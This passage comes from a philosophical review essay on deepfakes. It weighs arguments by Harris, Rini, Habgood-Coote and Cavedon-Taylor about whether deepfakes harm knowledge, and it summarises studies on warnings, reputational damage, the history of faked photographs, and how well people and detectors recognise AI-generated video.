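Some evidence also suggests that viewers judge sources by signs that are easy to fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the effects of deepfakes, describes an experiment that varied the view and follower counts shown with a YouTube video. More views made the video seem more credible, and more followers made it seem more authentic. Anyone with enough automated accounts can inflate both counts. Harris's defence requires people to know which sources deserve trust, but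 this experiment suggests that many rely on these counts instead.

### Harm without belief

Harris's second thesis is that a deepfake can do harm even if nobody believes it. Someone who sees a politician behaving disgracefully in a video from a dubious source may correctly reject the video but still come to associate the politician with that behaviour. Good judgement about sources doesn't prevent this, because the viewer has already seen the video. Harris suggests that these associations may be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls "aliefs", automatic responses that need not match what a person believes, but his argument doesn't depend on her theory. His example is an obviously edited video of Joe Biden that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 election. It could have damaged Biden's image even though it was neither a deepfake nor deceptive.

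Most deepfakes are pornographic rather than political. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, cite a study by the security firm DeepTrace that put the share at 96% of those online. The people who make these videos know they are fake, but Harris argues that making one can still strengthen sexual associations with the person shown, which may partly explain why it is wrong even if the maker never shares it. Rini and Cohen instead call the wrong "virtual domination", because the maker decides what a real woman's likeness does sexually, without her consent and as if she had no will of her own. On their account, the wrong would remain even if the video changed nobody's associations.

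A person may also have to respond to a fabrication. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows that nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. A deepfake of the act would be harder to ignore than a rumour. Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary harm" for wrongly forcing someone to say something. They argue that it harms people as speakers, even if everyone accepts the denial.

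A deepfake can do harm even if what it conveys is true. In 2001, a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years she avoided discussing the subject with reporters. If someone had released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian, respectable media would have treated it as news. She would have had to disown the video and, in doing so, either confirm or deny the rumour. If journalists followed Harris's advice and ignored videos from unknown sources, people in her position would face less pressure. But that would not help once a video had spread so widely that people took silence as an answer.

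Rini and Cohen's most speculative example is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone uses many slightly altered videos of a person's past to make them doubt their own memory. Unlike the other harms, this one works only if the victim takes the videos seriously. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people watched a doctored video that seemed to show them cheating at a gambling game. The participants agreed to sign confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. The experiment shows that fake footage can override a memory of one's own actions, but not that a series of fakes could destroy a person's trust in their memory as a whole. Ching and colleagues found two studies of deepfakes and false memories, neither about people's own lives. In both, deepfakes created false memories, but no more effectively than written text did.

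### Do people discount a video they know is fake?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer admits eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the first two experiments, a comparison group saw a version with background noise covering the incriminating words. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

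| Experiment | Words covered by noise | Deepfake without warning | Deepfake with warning | Warned and believed it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 12% | not tested | 53% | 54% |
| 2 (bribe) | 10% | 86% | 47% | 45% |
| 3 (eating meat) | not tested | 88% | 56% | 50% |

The last column includes only 30 to 52 people per experiment, and in the second experiment some of them had seen only a general warning about deepfakes. Still, about half of those who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway. They came to believe that the person was guilty, which is more than forming an association. The result is more of a problem for Harris's first thesis than a support for his second, because many participants used the video after being told it was unreliable.

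However, the official and the influencer were invented, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which the character was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Warnings also lead some people to discount genuine videos. When the researchers put the same warning on a genuine version of the bribe video, the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%.

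In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues tested whether discrediting the speaker in a deepfake would make a warning more effective. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, using a deepfake in which a woman says she saw a local politician flee a car crash. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove the video's effect. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the video had when the woman was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning. This is only indirect evidence against Harris, because the researchers discredited the woman in the video, not its publisher.

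Experiments with real politicians come closer to the harm Harris describes. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi appearing to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found these videos far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, especially if they were supporters.

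Some of this damage may be due to lingering belief. A supporter who thinks there is a 20% chance that Pelosi said it has some reason to think less of her. But fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos without repairing the politicians' reputations, as one would expect if the damage came from associations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

That recovery is important because none of the 22 papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed had followed participants over time. Ching and colleagues had suggested a possible "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they rejected it, so its influence grows. Hameleers and colleagues found that the influence shrank over a week. A real campaign might do more lasting damage by repeating a fake. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once.

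It is also unclear how much of the harm is due to video. Only six of the 22 papers compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. Two found that people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text, two found them no more credible, and the other two were the studies of false memories. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes a later Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians shown, though the same claims in plain text were often just as effective. But only four of the 20 experiments in the review tested the quality of their deepfakes by asking people how credible they were, so some of the weak results may be due to poor fakes.

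## Are deepfakes new, and is the problem technological?

In 2018, journalists warned of an "infopocalypse" in which people could no longer trust their eyes. Habgood-Coote calls this outlook the "epistemic apocalypse narrative" and finds three claims at its centre:

- Deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain and share knowledge.
- They have no historical precedent.
- The solutions to them are technological.

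He disputes all three. He also uses "deepfake" more broadly than Fallis or Rini, for anything made with both a recording device and deep learning, whether or not it deceives anyone. This includes even a photograph from a camera that uses deep learning to focus, which he admits is unintuitive. But most of his arguments concern deceptive fakes.

### Relying on a recording as on a thermometer

Rini distinguishes between seeing for oneself and taking someone's word. Habgood-Coote thinks this leaves out a third possibility, relying on a social practice, which he finds in the work of Dominic Lopes and Sandy Goldberg. Lopes asked why digital photography, which makes manipulation easy, had caused no catastrophe. He answered that newsrooms and forensic labs treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Goldberg, writing about instruments, argues that someone who reads a thermometer takes nobody's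 word for the temperature but does rely on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Goldberg calls this reliance "diffuse" because it is on a whole practice and its norms, with no one person to hold responsible. People also rely diffusely when they think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now".

On Habgood-Coote's view, a video is like a thermometer reading. Viewers are justified in believing it if the people who film, edit and distribute videos generally follow good norms. Anyone who passes off a deepfake as real breaks those norms and weakens that justification. But people were already breaking them with misleading cuts, false captions and altered speeds. Deepfakes therefore make video somewhat less trustworthy than it was, and it was never as trustworthy as eyesight.

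This weakens Rini's argument more than Fallis's. Rini's argument requires videos to change from perceptual evidence into testimony, and if viewers have always relied on a social practice, there is no such clear change. Fallis's requires only an increase in false positives. Norms also help to explain his numbers, since the chance of a false video stays near 0.005 while most people follow the norms and rises towards 0.1 when many don't. Habgood-Coote's conclusion, that deepfakes bring a "quantitative downgrade", is very close to Fallis's.

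Rini could reply that relying on a practice is different from relying on a witness. Nixon's tape could contradict him because listeners didn't have to take anyone's word for what he had said. If norms became so weak that viewers had to ask who supplied each video and whether that person was honest, they would be relying on individuals again, which is the change in kind that Rini describes. Habgood-Coote shows that the mere existence of deepfakes doesn't cause this change, but a bad enough breakdown of norms might.

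He anticipates the objection that deepfakes will cause such a breakdown. He replies that faking was so common in the past that anyone who raises this objection would have to doubt recordings in general.

### Faked photographs since the 1840s

Early photographers struggled to capture land and sky in one exposure, so many combined two negatives, sometimes using the same sky in several pictures. By the 1850s, exhibitions included retouched photographs, and photographic societies in London and Paris were trying to keep them out. Habgood-Coote takes much of this history from Mia Fineman's book on photo manipulation before Photoshop.

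Alarm about fakes is almost as old. William Mumler used multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", which seemed to show ghosts beside his sitters. After his trial in 1869, a writer in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The writer imagined a fake of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher embracing a woman, and worried that such fakes would harm private reputations and confuse future historians.

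Two years later, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly ruled the city. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and painted over the joins. He labelled the scenes with dates and names, and they sold widely as prints and postcards. In a 2023 Cardiff University blog post, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, Habgood-Coote writes that the pictures seem to have convinced much of the French public. In his paper, he writes more cautiously that it is unclear whether people took them to be genuine.

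Newspapers routinely altered photographs. Until the 1880s, engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them, and retouching continued after new printing methods made copying unnecessary. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". According to the historian Andie Tucher, reporters had also been inventing colourful details, but by the late 1890s they were building a professional identity around facts, and "fake" had changed from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers then used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Habgood-Coote takes this to show that people dealt with manipulation as much by changing their norms as by changing the technology.

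Unaltered photographs could also mislead. Until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated film for white skin, so photographs often hid darker faces in artificial shadow. Diffuse reliance explains this well, because viewers were relying on the film's designers.

The history shows that deceptive recordings are not new, but Rini never claimed they were. She describes the fairy photographs that fooled Arthur Conan Doyle in 1920 and the teams who retouched Stalin's former comrades out of pictures, and she calls this a century-long trend. Habgood-Coote is unfair to say that she presents such examples as isolated exceptions. She expects worse from deepfakes mainly because of their speed, their volume and the lack of a further backstop.

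The history also doesn't refute an opponent who predicts a breakdown of norms. That person can say that readers learned little from newspaper photographs in 1890 and a great deal in 1970, and that they may soon learn little from online video. Such an opponent doubts particular sources in particular periods, not all recordings. The blog post adds that if Rini were right, widespread faking should have made American readers sceptical of newspaper photographs. But its evidence concerns debates among photographers and doesn't show what readers believed.

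### Can norms bind anonymous users?

News photographers had names, employers and careers to protect, and they wanted the public to respect their profession. Someone who posts a fake video from an anonymous account may have none of these reasons to behave well. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, points out that politicians arguably owe voters a duty that reformers can appeal to, while people who make deepfakes do not, especially if they live in another country. The newspapers also recovered slowly. In the 1920s and 1930s, decades after "fake" had become an insult, the *New York Evening Graphic* was still staging scenes with actors and pasting in celebrities' heads.

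Habgood-Coote does give an example from outside a profession. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. It shows that scattered users can enforce a norm without an employer or a professional body, but they could do so only because they could recognise the impostors. Before users can shame someone for posting a convincing deepfake, somebody has to establish that it is fake, which may take forensic software.

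Norms are easier to enforce on the companies that host videos and provide the tools for making them, since there are fewer of them and they have more to lose. Habgood-Coote suggests removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning forums from mainstream sites and taking down open-source tools. Reddit banned its deepfake community in early 2018, but Rini reports that a security firm found 15,000 deepfakes online in summer 2019, nearly double the number from earlier that year. A ban by one site did not stop the growth, though there might have been more deepfakes without it.

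The recovery of news photography is therefore a good reason to think that norms can work for newsrooms, and perhaps for platforms, but much less reason to think that anonymous users will restrain themselves.

### The case against relying on detectors

Habgood-Coote borrows Meredith Broussard's term "technochauvinism" for three habits: treating social problems as technological ones, overestimating what machines can do, and ignoring the people who design, run and maintain them. With deepfakes, people look for better detectors when they could be asking why so many viewers distrust the media, often with good reason. He also objects to remedies that defend established news organisations without addressing their failings. He thinks the worst harms will probably fall on women and racialised minorities, whom deepfakes can demean even if nobody is fooled.

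He cites page 7 of Rini's paper as an example of faith in technological solutions, but on that page she argues against relying on detection software. She expects that any success may be temporary because of the arms race that Fallis also predicts, and notes that intelligence services may have better tools than anyone has published. She also doubts that even a reliable detector would solve the social problem, because corrections rarely travel as far as the original fakes and people often don't believe the corrections.

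Habgood-Coote also treats Fallis inconsistently. He lists Fallis among those who developed the apocalypse narrative, then says a few pages later that Fallis describes only a quantitative change, which does not really support that narrative. Fallis's remedies also include making fakes riskier to publish and checking where videos come from, neither of which depends on a detector.

Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, agrees with Habgood-Coote that technology alone will not solve the problem, and explains more of the reasons. Detectors learn from existing fakes and may miss new kinds. A fake that a detector misses may then seem more trustworthy, and so may a genuine clip with a false caption. Harris cites an experiment on news headlines in which warnings on some false stories made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

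He also worries about false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when fakes are rare. Suppose that one video in 1,000 is a deepfake, and that a detector catches 95% of deepfakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. Among a million videos, it would flag 950 deepfakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. This worry depends on Harris's assumption that genuine videos will continue to vastly outnumber deepfakes. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by forensics expert Hany Farid that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If half of the videos were deepfakes, 99% of the same detector's warnings would be right. False alarms would then be a minor problem, but an unchecked video would carry much less information.

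Even an accurate detector helps only people who trust it. Many Americans distrust technology companies, and partisans may reject a label that goes against their side. Harris's most distinctive objection is that relying on detectors threatens "epistemic autonomy". He thinks people can rely on others and still be autonomous, provided that their choice of whom to rely on reflects their own values and judgement. Most users' reliance on an opaque detector on a social media platform would not meet this condition. If its labels regularly contradicted what they thought they saw, they might begin to doubt that they can learn from any video by watching it. Doctors who use diagnostic software are in a better position, because they can learn about it in their training and its results are rarely political.

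But if people can't tell fakes from genuine videos, this self-doubt is justified, and removing the detector would not restore that ability. The objection is also weaker when newsroom staff use the detector to help check footage, because viewers then choose which newsroom to trust, and Harris himself counts that choice as an exercise of autonomy.

### How good are fakes and detectors now?

In 2023, Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky". In the 2022 fake surrender video of Volodymyr Zelensky, the head sat off-centre on the neck and was a different colour. Convincing fakes then required large sets of images, knowledge of the software, a powerful computer and often a skilled impersonator. He acknowledged that better deepfakes might come soon. Better ones now exist, and they take little skill to make.

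Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, all without sound, to 87 people with no professional experience with AI or video. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Type of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 64% |
| Still image that AI turned into video | 79% |
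| Real video that AI extended beyond its frame | 49% |
| Video made from a typed description, with Google's Veo 3 | 43% |

If a clip were equally likely to be real or to come from Veo 3, one of these participants judging it to be real would raise the probability that it was real only from 50% to 53%. Participants also mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI, though they may have been more suspicious than usual because they knew they were looking for fakes. The test used only six Veo clips, which the researchers chose for their quality, and none of the themes was political speech. Fakes of a familiar politician may be easier to spot.

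In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with footage of wars, disasters and other crises. They gave nine generators the first frame of a real clip and had them generate the rest. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, one of the best. Still images have also become harder to judge. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das found that American adults had identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney more often, about 71% of the time.

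Software did no better on the crisis footage. On older tests, seven conventional detectors had picked out the fake between 68% and 99% of the time when given one real clip and one fake. On the new clips, their averages fell to between 44% and 57%. Liang and colleagues also tested AI models trained specifically to detect generated video. These caught 46% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media.

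With provenance labelling, a camera or generator marks a file to show where it came from, so viewers do not have to judge a video by how it looks. Veo 3, for example, adds a watermark called SynthID. A mark can identify even a perfect fake, but only if the generator added one, it survives and someone checks for it. People who run open-source generators on their own computers can leave the mark out, so a missing mark does not show that a video is genuine.

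These results support Habgood-Coote's doubts about detectors but not his doubts about realism. His claim that people overestimate the technology depends on fakes being crude, as does his suggestion that society might make deepfakes rarer by letting the skills needed to make them disappear. His account of diffuse reliance and the history do not depend on this. He also wrote that pornographic deepfakes were far from good enough to convince anyone, and that viewers could infer that a famous actor had not made such a film. Neither point protects a private person today, because fakes have improved and strangers know nothing about her that would make the video implausible.

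Better fakes make social norms more important, because viewers are less able to protect themselves by looking closely. Better fakes also make those norms harder to enforce. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who are overconfident about spotting AI-generated video are more inclined to share videos, so some people who spread fakes may sincerely think they have checked them.

### Would more honest politics help deepfakes?

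Cavedon-Taylor raises a problem for social remedies. He first rejects pessimism, his term for the view that deepfakes will damage elections. Deepfakes have obviously harmed women, but he argues that they have had almost no measurable effect on elections. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination used fake images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's chief medical adviser during the pandemic, yet Trump won the nomination. A study of ten other countries that year also found little effect. Cavedon-Taylor doesn't think poor quality explains this, because as early as 2019 a cloned voice persuaded an energy company employee to send fraudsters $243,000.

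His explanation is that politics already contains so much spin and lying that voters don't take new information very seriously. Deepfakes can't make matters much worse, and few people find it worthwhile to produce them. The catch-22 is that the lying continues without reform, but if reformers made politicians more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and deepfakes would then be more likely to fool them. He calls his view "nihilistic", but claims only that deepfakes are one reason against reform, which other reasons may outweigh.

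Cavedon-Taylor also rejects some philosophers' optimistic prediction that fakes will become harmless because people will stop believing videos once fakes are everywhere. He replies that voters would then lose their main way of holding politicians to what they have said. He also relies on Harris's point that a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it.

The evidence from elections is weaker against Rini than he suggests, because she predicts a gradual decline in honesty as people lose faith in recordings, which could happen without a deepfake changing a result. The catch-22 depends on trust spreading from honest politicians to all political information. Cavedon-Taylor offers no direct evidence that it would, and he presents his view as a possibility, not a forecast. If voters came to trust politicians and broadcasters with good records but stayed wary of unknown accounts, reform would help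 fakers much less. Fakers would still have more to gain by hijacking or imitating a trusted source, so the catch-22 would not disappear entirely.

Habgood-Coote thinks there are still "important reasons to be pessimistic about our epistemic situation", and he warns readers not to conclude that he sees no reason for concern about deepfakes. But he thinks that asking whether deepfakes are bad is the wrong question, and he would rather people asked how to design better norms for making and sharing recordings.
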